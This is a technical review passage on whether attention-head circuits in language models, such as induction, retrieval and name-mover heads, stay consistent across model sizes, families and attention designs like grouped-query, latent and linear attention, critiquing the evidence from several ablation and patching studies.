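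Lin and colleagues' per-token results stop at 13 billion parameters, and the evidence for stable scores comes from one model family at 30 billion. Nobody appears to have tested either claim on a frontier model. A researcher could run the basic test on a large open-weight model without ablation, by recording which heads are active at each step in several documents and counting how many of them are on a list made from other documents.

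## Whether circuits stay the same as models grow or change family

Retrieval heads identified in one model cannot be used to locate those in another. The circuit may carry over better, because two circuits can share an algorithm (the steps they follow) without having the same number of heads or having them in the same positions. On simple tasks, the algorithm seems to change little as models grow within one family, but the number of heads varies and their positions hardly match. Between families, even the algorithm may differ.

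### One circuit in Pythia models of different sizes

The main evidence for consistency comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks:

| Task | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
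| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

Each prompt had a corrupted version with a different answer. For example, if Mary gives the drink, the answer is "John". The researchers scored each connection by using the model's gradients to estimate how much the output would change if that connection alone carried its activity from the corrupted prompt. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while all other connections carried activity from the corrupted prompt. These circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

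The pronoun and agreement circuits consist mostly of MLPs, so the evidence about attention heads comes from the other two tasks. Only for the first, the name task, did Tigges and colleagues check whether the algorithm stayed the same. Other researchers had already mapped its circuit in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, it has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
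2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pass this information to the last token, which makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

The researchers tested each step with path patching, which changes only the signal that one component sends to another. They measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected type. In a hypothetical example, the effects of all earlier heads on the name-movers add up to 2 logits, and the S-inhibition heads contribute 1.4 of those. The S-inhibition heads then account for 70% of that step.

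In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, they stayed fairly stable for the rest of training. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. The 160-million-parameter model did the task without duplicate-token heads.

Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began to copy names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, but the model still did the task well. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" weakened just as a head in another layer took over.

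So the algorithm stayed the same across a 17-fold increase in size, but the test is loose, because if heads of the expected type account for 50% of a step, a second mechanism could account for the rest. Findings also differ on the role of copy-suppression heads. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score, while Gupta and colleagues found that they reduced the right answer's lead. The two groups may have picked out different heads.

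Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in Pythia's 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because it would have taken too much compute, and tested only how well those models did the tasks. The largest model in their circuit search therefore has 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, has over 60 times as many, and Llama 3 70B has 25 times as many. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their current flagship models, so the size difference is unknown, but it is almost certainly greater than that.

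### How many heads a circuit uses

Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tended to have larger circuits. The number of components in a circuit correlated with model size at 0.6 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for the name and agreement tasks, and 0.9 for the greater-than task, though these correlations come from only a handful of models. In the larger models, more heads shared each role, so the heads did not become more specialised as their number grew. The larger circuits also changed less during training.

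Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that induction circuits stay at 3 to 11 heads and grow more slowly than the total number of heads. The work is a preprint by a single author. Xu gave each model a sequence of the form A B … A and counted a head as part of the circuit if it paid B at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it attended to all tokens equally. The percentages here are own arithmetic from Xu's counts:

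| Model | Induction heads | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 3–6 | 144 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE (7B, of which 1B active per token) | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

This is weak evidence for slower growth. Pythia 1B is larger than Pythia 410M but has only a third as many heads, and its induction circuit is smaller in nearly the same proportion. The circuit is therefore close to a fixed share of the heads in Pythia, the only family that appears twice. The shares in OLMo and OLMoE are lower, but those models also differ from Pythia in their training data and design.

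The number of induction heads counted also depends on the threshold. Pythia 1B has 3 at a threshold of 50, 6 at 30 and 11 at 10, and only ablating all 11 reduced its accuracy to zero. In OLMo 1B, two very selective heads accounted for nearly the whole effect.

Another problem with the ablations is that the three models of about a billion active parameters rarely solved the test even with all their heads intact. Ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25% in Pythia 1B, from 1% to 0.05% in OLMo, and from 4.8% to zero in OLMoE. When Xu ablated random heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B as a control for the 11-head set, accuracy rose to 8% on average over eight draws, and in another draw it reached 36%. Because accuracy can rise this much when random heads are ablated, it is an unreliable basis for counting heads. A check on ordinary web text is more reassuring. At positions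 where the next word had already occurred in the text, ablating OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads.

The results from Pythia and from Xu's models may be compatible. Tigges and colleagues counted all the components, including MLPs, needed to keep 80% of a model's performance, while Xu counted heads with one strong attention pattern. The number of heads in the same circuit can therefore stay flat under one definition and grow under the other.

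### Positions differ even between training runs

Xu also trained a model with 51 million parameters six times, changing only the random seed. In every run, the model learned to find a codeword earlier in the text and repeat it. In one run, four heads stood out, all in the first of the model's eight layers. In the other five runs, the heads that stood out were all in the last three layers.

The positions of heads can therefore differ even when the architecture, data and task are identical, so it is unsurprising that Wu and colleagues found low correlations between the retrieval heads of different model families.

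Heads match much better when models share their pretraining. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) reports that matching heads by layer and number works well between copies of a model fine-tuned on different datasets. In the 124-million-parameter model in the table, the same five induction heads passed Xu's threshold before and after a second phase of training on a different web collection. That phase covered only about half a billion tokens, whereas the changes in Pythia-160M took tens of billions, so longer training might have changed which heads passed.

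### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE on the same tasks

The circuits in Pythia came from models that share their training data and much of their design. In a companion preprint, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, on the name task and three others. Xu selected heads by where they attend and ablated each group in turn. For the name task, these are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

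| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important heads are of a different type in each model. Pythia depends on previous-token heads, while OLMo and OLMoE perform better without them. Xu concludes that the method of finding circuits works in every model, but that the circuits do not carry over from one model to another.

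That conclusion may be too strong, because parts of the circuit do recur. Ablating S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by almost the same number of points in Pythia and OLMo, and by far more than ablating random heads did. In OLMoE it left accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95. So all three models use these heads, but only Pythia and OLMo need them to get the answer right.

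The name-movers in Pythia also seem to contribute more than the table suggests. When Xu ablated them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 when only the S-inhibition heads were ablated. The model also favoured the wrong name on average. The name-movers apparently matter more once the S-inhibition heads are gone, which looks like redundancy or self-repair.

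This also helps reconcile the result with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name-movers and copy-suppression heads perform most of the last step in Pythia. They measured each head's direct contribution, while Xu measured the drop in performance after ablation, which self-repair can make much smaller. Xu also chose name-movers by where the heads attend, while Tigges and colleagues chose them by what they copy. The 82-point drop from ablating previous-token heads remains hard to explain, because one would expect those heads to act through induction heads, and ablating the induction heads lowered Pythia's performance by only one point.

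The differences were clearer on the greater-than task, which all three models solved 99.6% of the time. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the starting year lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. In OLMo, the lead of the right answers still shrank by about 2 logits, an effect that accuracy alone would not have shown.

OLMoE depended most on its previous-token heads in three of the four tasks. Ablating them lowered its score by 6 points on greater-than, 58 on continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and 38 on recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally rely on these heads. This would matter for frontier models, because many are mixtures of experts, but so far the hypothesis is based on one model.

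Xu also notes that no two of the 12 combinations of model and task have both the same most important heads and the same size of effect. This criterion is so strict that nearly any set of models would fail it. Xu also tested only one training run per model, so two runs of Pythia 1B might differ as much as Pythia and OLMo do.

### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models of up to 9 billion parameters in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from the student research workshop at ACL, a language processing conference. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and required at least 98% accuracy.

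The researchers then swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer, and patched one head at a time. A head's score is the share of the gap between the two answers that the patch closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{swapped}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where z measures how strongly the model favours the original answer. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that this head alone restored the answer.

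| Model | Highest score | Second highest | Layer of the top head (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 17 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 24 of 36 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 22 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 18 of 28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 15 of 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 25 of 42 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads at a similar relative depth, 61% to 67% of the way up, seem to write the answer. Bhardia and colleagues found that, in the two directions in which the model's activity varied most, prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" were mixed together before the layer with the top head and separate after it. Pushing the head's output along its main direction also shifted the answer, and often reversed it.

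The researchers traced the connections in most detail in Qwen2.5 3B, where a head in layer 20 feeds both of the top heads. One of these top heads contributes most to an MLP neuron that promotes "yes", and the other to one that promotes "no". They report a similar branching structure in the other Qwen models, although more heads contribute to it in Qwen3 1.7B.

The two kinds of prompt began to separate two layers before the one with the top head in Llama, and about seven layers before it in Gemma. The top head therefore seems to amplify an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the computation over many heads, and that the circuit in Qwen does not carry over to other families.

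Their numbers support this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but are less convincing for Llama, whose top head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one. The ratio is only 1.7 in Qwen2.5 7B, which they count as having a concentrated circuit. The case for Llama therefore depends on the earlier separation of the prompts. The method shows only the two largest directions, so the same signal could also exist earlier in Qwen, in a direction the plots leave out.

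Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the set, so size may explain part of the difference. Within Qwen, the top score falls from 0.37 at 3 billion parameters to 0.22 at 7 billion. Researchers could use existing models to test whether larger Qwen models look more like Gemma and smaller Gemma models look more like Qwen.

In all six models, patching the first digit of either number noticeably changed the answer, as one would expect from any sensible way of comparing four-digit numbers. The algorithm is the same in all six at this level of description, which is too general to identify the heads that carry it out.

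### Heads ranked on one task and ablated on another

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested how far the results of ablating retrieval heads carry over to other tasks and models. They built eight tasks that require finding facts in 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked a model's heads by the query-focused score, ablated the top heads, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

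Within each model, ablating heads chosen for one kind of fact also made the model worse at finding other kinds across a wide range of tasks, as one would expect if it has a common pool of retrieval heads. Restoring the ablated heads' normal outputs recovered much or nearly all of the answer's lost log-probability, while restoring low-ranked or random heads did not.

The researchers tested whether the same task yields the heads that do the most damage when ablated in different models. After correcting for the number of heads ablated, they found almost no agreement between models. R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.15, so the results in one model accounted for at most 15% of the variation in another. Agreement between models was higher on which tasks failed when retrieval heads were missing, with an R² of 0.18 to 0.59.

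If an ablation stops one model from finding a certain kind of fact, it may well do the same in another. This could help predict where an unexamined model is fragile. But the agreement between models may have little to do with the heads. Some facts are probably harder for any model to find, and a model is likely to fail at hard tasks first, however it is damaged.

Even within one model, tasks share attention heads only to a limited extent. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* found that head scores were much less similar between answering questions and citing the right document than among the question-answering tasks. Company filings may be too uniform to reveal such differences.

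*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a related experiment on models of up to 34 billion parameters. It studied heads that help a model recognise what kind of answer a few-shot task calls for. The researchers chose the top 3% of these heads using SST-2, a set of sentiment prompts, then ablated them and tested the models on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to nearly zero on three of the datasets and by less on two others. Two Qwen models showed a similar but weaker pattern.

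In Yi-34B, the ablation also did serious damage, but partly to different tasks. It harmed performance on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, more than on MR, a set of film reviews that the Llama models could no longer classify after the ablation. This is odd because MR is more similar to the prompts used to choose the heads. With only one model of this size, it is unclear whether the difference comes from the size or the family.

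### Extrapolating tenfold or a hundredfold

No study here follows one circuit from 1 to 9 billion parameters, so these studies don't support extrapolating to models with 90 or 900 billion. The Pythia results stop at 2.8 billion parameters, and the Qwen results cover a fourfold range of model sizes on a different task. The models with 8 and 9 billion parameters come from other families, and those are the models whose circuits appear to differ.

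The Pythia models also share their data and training setup, so their agreement across sizes shows only that size made little difference under one training recipe. A frontier model differs from Pythia in its recipe as well as its size, and comparisons between families suggest that the recipe matters even at a billion parameters.

For an easy task such as tracking names, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that the algorithm stays the same across a tenfold increase in size within one model family. Gupta and colleagues found name-retrieving and copy-suppression heads in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, which extends the evidence for the circuit's last step to models more than four times as large as the largest that Tigges and colleagues studied. But other properties can change suddenly, as self-repair did between two neighbouring model sizes in the same experiments.

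Xu's data don't give a usable prediction of how many heads an induction circuit will have, even in a model only ten times larger. OPT-66B has 4,608 heads. Its induction circuits should have 3 to 11 heads if the number stays constant as models grow, or 54 to 192 if the share stays at the 1.2% to 4.2% in Xu's table. The data are compatible with either. Kamath and colleagues steered 3–10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fits a constant share better, but they chose the heads in another way, and self-repair probably inflates the figure.

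**The positions.** These fail to match between two runs of the same small model, so there is nothing to extrapolate.

A hundredfold increase in model size also changes which tasks are worth explaining. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and nearly all of their models ended up equally good at them. A larger model gains little from a new way of tracking two names, but it may gain a lot from new methods on harder problems, which allow more than one solution. Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that circuits for such problems would follow different trends. If no small model can do a task, researchers have no small-model circuit to start from.

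Xu concludes that if the differences between families persist above 70 billion parameters, a circuit mapped in Llama 3 70B would not describe Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own search. Researchers could still use the earlier circuits to decide which kinds of head to test for, such as name-movers and S-inhibition heads. But finding a head with the right attention pattern does not establish that the model depends on it. When Xu ablated the apparent name-movers in Pythia, accuracy improved slightly.

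## Attention designs that the early studies did not cover

The model families compared so far differ in their training, and many also differ in how their attention layers work. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues described induction heads in models where every head had its own queries, keys and values. In newer models, heads often share keys and values or rebuild them from a compressed copy, and some models replace most of their attention layers with other mechanisms. Developers make these changes mainly to save memory and computation on long texts, but the changes also affect what a researcher switches off when ablating "one head".

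### What one head consists of

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values in the KV cache. Grouped-query attention (GQA) shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one key-value head. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only 4 key-value heads, so its cache is a seventh of the size it would otherwise be. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, write the output of query head h as

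$$O_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_{g(h)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V_{g(h)}$$

where g(h) is the group that head h belongs to and d_h is the length of a key. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and its own part of the output matrix. A researcher can therefore zero O_h, which silences one query head, or zero the shared values V, which in Qwen2.5-7B silences seven.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced, stores one short vector c per token and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it:

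$$c = W_D\,x, \qquad k_h = \big[\,W_K^h c\,;\ \text{position part}\,\big], \qquad v_h = W_V^h c$$

The position part of the key comes directly from x, the token's vector in the residual stream, rather than from c. A researcher can still ablate a single head, but any change to c affects all the heads in that layer.

Linear attention drops the list of stored tokens. Each head keeps a table of numbers S, called its state, which stays the same size however long the text is:

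$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Suppose a head has stored the value "steel" under the key (1, 0) and "wood" under (0, 1). The query (0, 1) then returns exactly "wood". If the head stores a third value under the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns "wood" plus 0.8 times the third value. Two-number keys can keep only two entries fully separate, so a long text causes interference. Gated DeltaNet, a newer version of this design, lets old entries fade and erases the value stored under a key before writing a new one. State-space models such as Mamba work in a similar way. A hybrid model combines layers of this kind with a few ordinary attention layers.

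A linear-attention head has no softmax weights, but researchers can still calculate how much each earlier token contributes to its output and plot the result like an attention map. In Mamba-1, the smallest unit is a channel, which is much narrower than an ordinary head.

Two other designs keep the softmax but limit which tokens a head can attend to. In sliding-window attention, a head attends only to the most recent tokens. In learned sparse attention, a small scoring network selects a few earlier tokens for each query, and the head applies ordinary attention to those. RTPurbo, the memory-saving method of Zhou and colleagues, adds a similar selection step to a model that has already been trained.

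### Designs in large open-weight models

Developers have used most of these designs in large models. DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, with 236 and 671 billion parameters, use MLA. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) describes Qwen3.5, Granite-4.0-H, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H as hybrids. Qwen3.5 has one ordinary attention layer after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, and the Granite models in that paper have four ordinary attention layers out of 40.

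Tan and colleagues describe Xiaomi's MiMo as combining full and sliding-window attention. They also cite GLM-5 as one of the projects that focused on full or sparse attention because models that mix full and linear attention are hard to train.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which led the open-weight models in September 2026, are newer than the models in these descriptions. A developer can change the attention design between versions, so a model's family name alone does not establish which kinds of head it has. None of the head studies described here examined any of the three models.

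### Whether GQA concentrates circuits

Some models in the earlier experiments, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5, already used GQA, and researchers found retrieval heads in all of them. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) goes further and argues that GQA concentrates a circuit in one or two heads, and that attention design predicts this concentration better than model size does. If this is right, large models with GQA could be easier to interpret than much smaller ones without it.

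He compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. The tasks were the name task, copying in random repeated sequences, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, he ablated heads one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance. These are the numbers of ablations he needed:

| Model | Names | Random sequences | Facts this model knows | Facts all three models in the family know |
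|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia 160M could not copy random sequences even when intact, so its entry in that column means little. The entry for facts in Qwen2.5 0.5B is uncertain because one passage in the text gives the number of ablations as eight instead of one. Venkatesh's claim that fact recall collapses onto a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends partly on which number is right.

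The bigger problem is that an ablation removes more in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, because Venkatesh zeroes the values and each key-value head in Qwen2.5 serves six or seven query heads. The five top-ranked heads for names in each Qwen2.5 model are neighbours in a single group, as one would expect if ablating any of them disables the whole group. The name task therefore took six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. Only one query head in the group may matter, but this experiment cannot show that.

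For the random sequences, Qwen2.5 7B may have needed fewer or more query heads silenced than Pythia 6.9B, which needed 28. The six ablations in Qwen2.5 7B silenced 7 query heads if they all fell within one group, and 42 if each fell in a different group.

It is also unclear whether the single ablation removes a circuit or damages the model more generally. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the same group in the first layer, layer 0, matters most for both names and facts. Ablating it lowered accuracy on facts by 97% in the smaller model and 93% in the larger, although the table's caption attributes those numbers to ablating all of layer 0. Every later layer uses layer 0's output. Tracking two names and recalling a capital are quite different computations, so the group may do something that both depend on, such as helping later layers tell tokens apart.

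As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. A better control would be to ablate another group in layer 0, or to check how well the model still predicts ordinary text. He could also ablate the original layer-0 group on the random sequences. He apparently ranked heads by attention there, so he may never have removed that group. If copying collapsed too, general damage to the model would be the more likely explanation.

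The same table contains signs that size matters. On the facts that each Pythia model can recall, the number of ablations falls from 135 to 4 as the models grow. But the larger models can recall more facts, and changing only the set of facts moves the number for Pythia 6.9B from 4 to 93. In Qwen2.5, the most important group for names is in layer 23 at 0.5 billion parameters and in layer 0 at the two larger sizes.

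Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. He also phrased the fact prompts differently for each family. Results from other models suggest that GQA alone does not produce concentrated circuits. Wu and colleagues found that about 3–6% of heads were retrieval heads both in Llama 2 7B, which uses standard attention, and in Mistral 7B and Yi, which use GQA. Gemma 2 9B also uses GQA, but Bhardia and colleagues found that none of its heads stood out when the model compared two numbers.

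Venkatesh's results suggest that shared key-value heads can be bottlenecks in Qwen2.5, but they don't establish that attention design matters more than scale. Testing that would require training models on the same data with and without grouped-query attention, at several sizes, and ablating single query heads.

### Induction heads in a small MLA model

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model with MLA and looked for familiar types of heads in it. The model has 192 heads in 24 layers. For each token, each layer stores a compressed vector of 128 numbers, where standard attention would store 1,024. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, whereas Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads in several layers of a model. S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the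 same layer.

The evidence that these are induction heads is fairly weak. On average they put only 19–25% of their attention on the token that followed an earlier match, while the best previous-token heads put about 95% or more on the previous token. The test texts were 50 passages of 64 tokens from simple children's stories. Most repeated words in such passages are probably common ones like "the", and what followed "the" last time is a poor guide to what comes next. Random repeated sequences would have been a cleaner test. The researchers did not ablate any of the heads, so it is not known whether the model needs them.

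S and colleagues trained the model only once and had no matching model with standard attention. The five heads might be spread over several layers with another random seed, or might share a layer even without MLA. DeepSeek-V3 is also more than 5,800 times larger than their model. They list all of these limits and present the work as a source of hypotheses.

The researchers also tested what the compressed vector contains by training simple classifiers on it. At layer 12, a classifier could identify the token 73% of the time from the compressed vector, compared with 97% from the full residual stream. When token positions were divided into 16 bins, a classifier could identify the correct bin 22% of the time from the compressed vector and 37% from the residual stream. The researchers call 22% close to chance, but chance is about 6%, so the compressed vector retains some information about position.

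If larger MLA models also lose part of a token's identity, matching exact tokens could be harder for their heads than matching broader features. Nobody has tested this, and compression in a model of DeepSeek-V3's size may be far less severe relative to the information its heads need.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Evidence on hybrids is better, because researchers have disabled heads in models with 7 billion parameters. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes retrieval as the work of two heads. The models were given a dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84", one per line, and asked for the value of one key. A gather head collects the content of each line into the line break at its end. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to the line breaks and copies the value from the one that matches the question.

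The researchers found such a pair in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the last 14 of its 32 layers and all but one head in each of the two highest remaining layers. The reduced model still correctly answered 66% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects in which the model gives the letter of the right answer. Without either of the two heads, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing.

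This dependence is much weaker in the complete model. With a dictionary of 20 entries, the intact Llama-3.1-8B found 85.6% of the values, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Other heads can evidently do part of what these two heads do, and cutting the model down had removed many of them.

Bick and colleagues also found the two steps in models without ordinary attention. Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B are both state-space models, and Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers forced the selected heads in cut-down versions of these models to read only the tokens needed for gathering or aggregating, MMLU accuracy matched that of the unmodified models. Falcon-Mamba is the more convincing case, because Llamba may have inherited the arrangement from Llama, whose gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers.

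State-space models seem to do this less efficiently. Their equivalent of an attention map is less sharply focused, so it also picks up information from neighbouring tokens. The cut-down Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Falcon-Mamba kept 86% with four. However, Falcon-Mamba's four units are narrow Mamba-1 channels, so they are not equivalent to four Llama heads.

Hybrid models appear to rely on ordinary attention for aggregation. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues selected nine of its attention heads that were especially important for MMLU and blocked them from passing anything to the last token of the prompt. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests that need knowledge but little retrieval stayed at about 70%. All the Mamba-2 layers were still working, so they could not do the aggregation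 alone.

Zamba2 also complicates counting heads, because it has only two sets of attention weights and reuses them at several depths. The researchers counted a head separately at each depth, which gives a higher total than counting it once.

### Linear attention prepares the question

These experiments show that the lookup happens in ordinary attention, but not how the head's query comes to match "scallops" rather than some other key. Zeng and colleagues studied this in hybrid models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families, using dictionaries with eight entries. They found that linear attention builds the query and ordinary attention uses it to find the entry.

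In Qwen3.5-9B, the lookup first appears in layer 19, an ordinary attention layer. The researchers call the three linear-attention layers just before it the address block. They took two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and one about "ginger". At the last token of the "ginger" prompt, they replaced the block's output with its output from the "banana" prompt. The model then gave the value for "banana" in 99% of such pairs. Replacing the output of any other linear-attention block, or of any single layer within the address block, had no effect.

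The researchers then tested the query and keys separately. When they calculated layer 19's attention using the query from a run without the address block and the usual keys, it picked the right entry in only about half the prompts. With the usual query and the keys from the run without the block, it picked the right entry every time. So the block shapes layer 19's query and has little influence on the entries' keys.

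Ablation alone would have made the address block look unimportant, because Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question in the main prompt format when Zeng and colleagues removed it. Layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers recovered the answer. Larger dense models compensated more. Averaged over prompt formats, accuracy without the block was 6% at 0.8 billion parameters, 41% at 2 billion, and above 90% at 4 and 9 billion. The 27-billion-parameter model has several address blocks, and it lost no accuracy without them. In contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models compensated less.

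Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, also has several address blocks, and its accuracy fell to 34% without them. The difference from the 27-billion-parameter model could be due to either size or the mixture-of-experts design.

The address block also works in a model from another family. Zeng and colleagues replaced the address block in a 1-billion-parameter Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Granite's accuracy was 92% with the Qwen block, 28% with that block's linear attention switched off, and 1% with no address block. The two models use different kinds of linear attention and come from different developers. This transfer is stronger evidence of a shared function than two similar-looking attention maps, although the task is very simple.

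The effects of damaging a model's earliest layers are hard to interpret. Switching off linear attention in Qwen3.5-9B's first linear-attention block reduced retrieval accuracy to zero, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 10.6 to 1,059. When the researchers replaced the block with a simple linear map that handles each token separately and so cannot retrieve anything, retrieval accuracy returned to 100%. The block was necessary only because it keeps tokens distinguishable for later layers. The layer-0 heads that Venkatesh ablated in Qwen2.5 might be necessary for the same reason.

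### Replacing all but a few heads

If retrieval really depends on a few heads, a developer should be able to keep those and replace the rest with linear attention. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 336. They ablated each head in turn on the dictionary task, kept the ones whose loss hurt most, put Mamba-type heads in place of the others, and trained the result to imitate the original model. These are the hybrids' average scores on five tests that need retrieval, as a percentage of the original model's average:

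| Attention heads kept | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 90.4 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| 20 | 95.8 | 96.9 |

The choice of heads mattered more than their number. When the researchers instead kept three whole layers of Llama, with 96 heads, the result ranged from 82% to 95.5%, depending on the layers.

The average slightly overstates how well the 10-head hybrid version of Llama performs, because one of the five tests is the dictionary task used to choose the heads. It nearly matched the original on that task and did slightly better in school mathematics. On the other three tests, it reached 90–92% of the original's score.

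Ten heads are 2% of the 512, and far fewer than the roughly 100 that do most of the retrieving in Lin and colleagues' models. But this hybrid was retrained a lot, so the new components could have taken over some of the work. In a version with 20 attention heads, 5 of the 492 Mamba-type heads were still crucial for the dictionary task after training. Bick and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters and say that a larger one might need more heads.

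HydraHead, the method of Tan and colleagues, keeps a quarter of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B and replaces the rest with Gated DeltaNet. The researchers chose the heads by activation patching on needle tests. They froze later attention layers during patching, so that those layers could not compensate and hide a head's importance. They also included heads that act through other heads. The following scores compare this selection with a version that keeps the last quarter of the heads in every layer, whatever those heads do:

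| Test | Last quarter of each layer | Heads chosen by patching |
|---|---|---|
| One needle, 16,000–32,000 tokens | 85.6 | 98.7 |
| One needle, 64,000–256,000 tokens | 62.6 | 81.7 |
| Several keys, 16,000–32,000 tokens | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Several keys, 64,000–256,000 tokens | 13.7 | 25.9 |
| Hard reasoning and knowledge tests | 28.7 | 31.7 |

Selecting heads this way improved results most on needle tests and much less on reasoning. Another hybrid in the same study used a 4,000-token sliding window in every layer and no full attention. It scored 47.3 on the hard reasoning tests, far above HydraHead, but only 20.8 on single-needle tests at up to 32,000 tokens. Heads that are useless for long-distance retrieval can evidently matter for other tasks, and a selection based on needle tests will miss them.

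Tan and colleagues also report that keeping one head in eight gave about the same long-text performance as a more common hybrid design that keeps one layer in four. Memory use falls by less than the share of heads removed. With a quarter of its heads, HydraHead needs 35% of the original KV cache, probably because Qwen3 uses GQA, where a shared key-value head has to stay if any of its query heads does.

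### Fewer and wider heads

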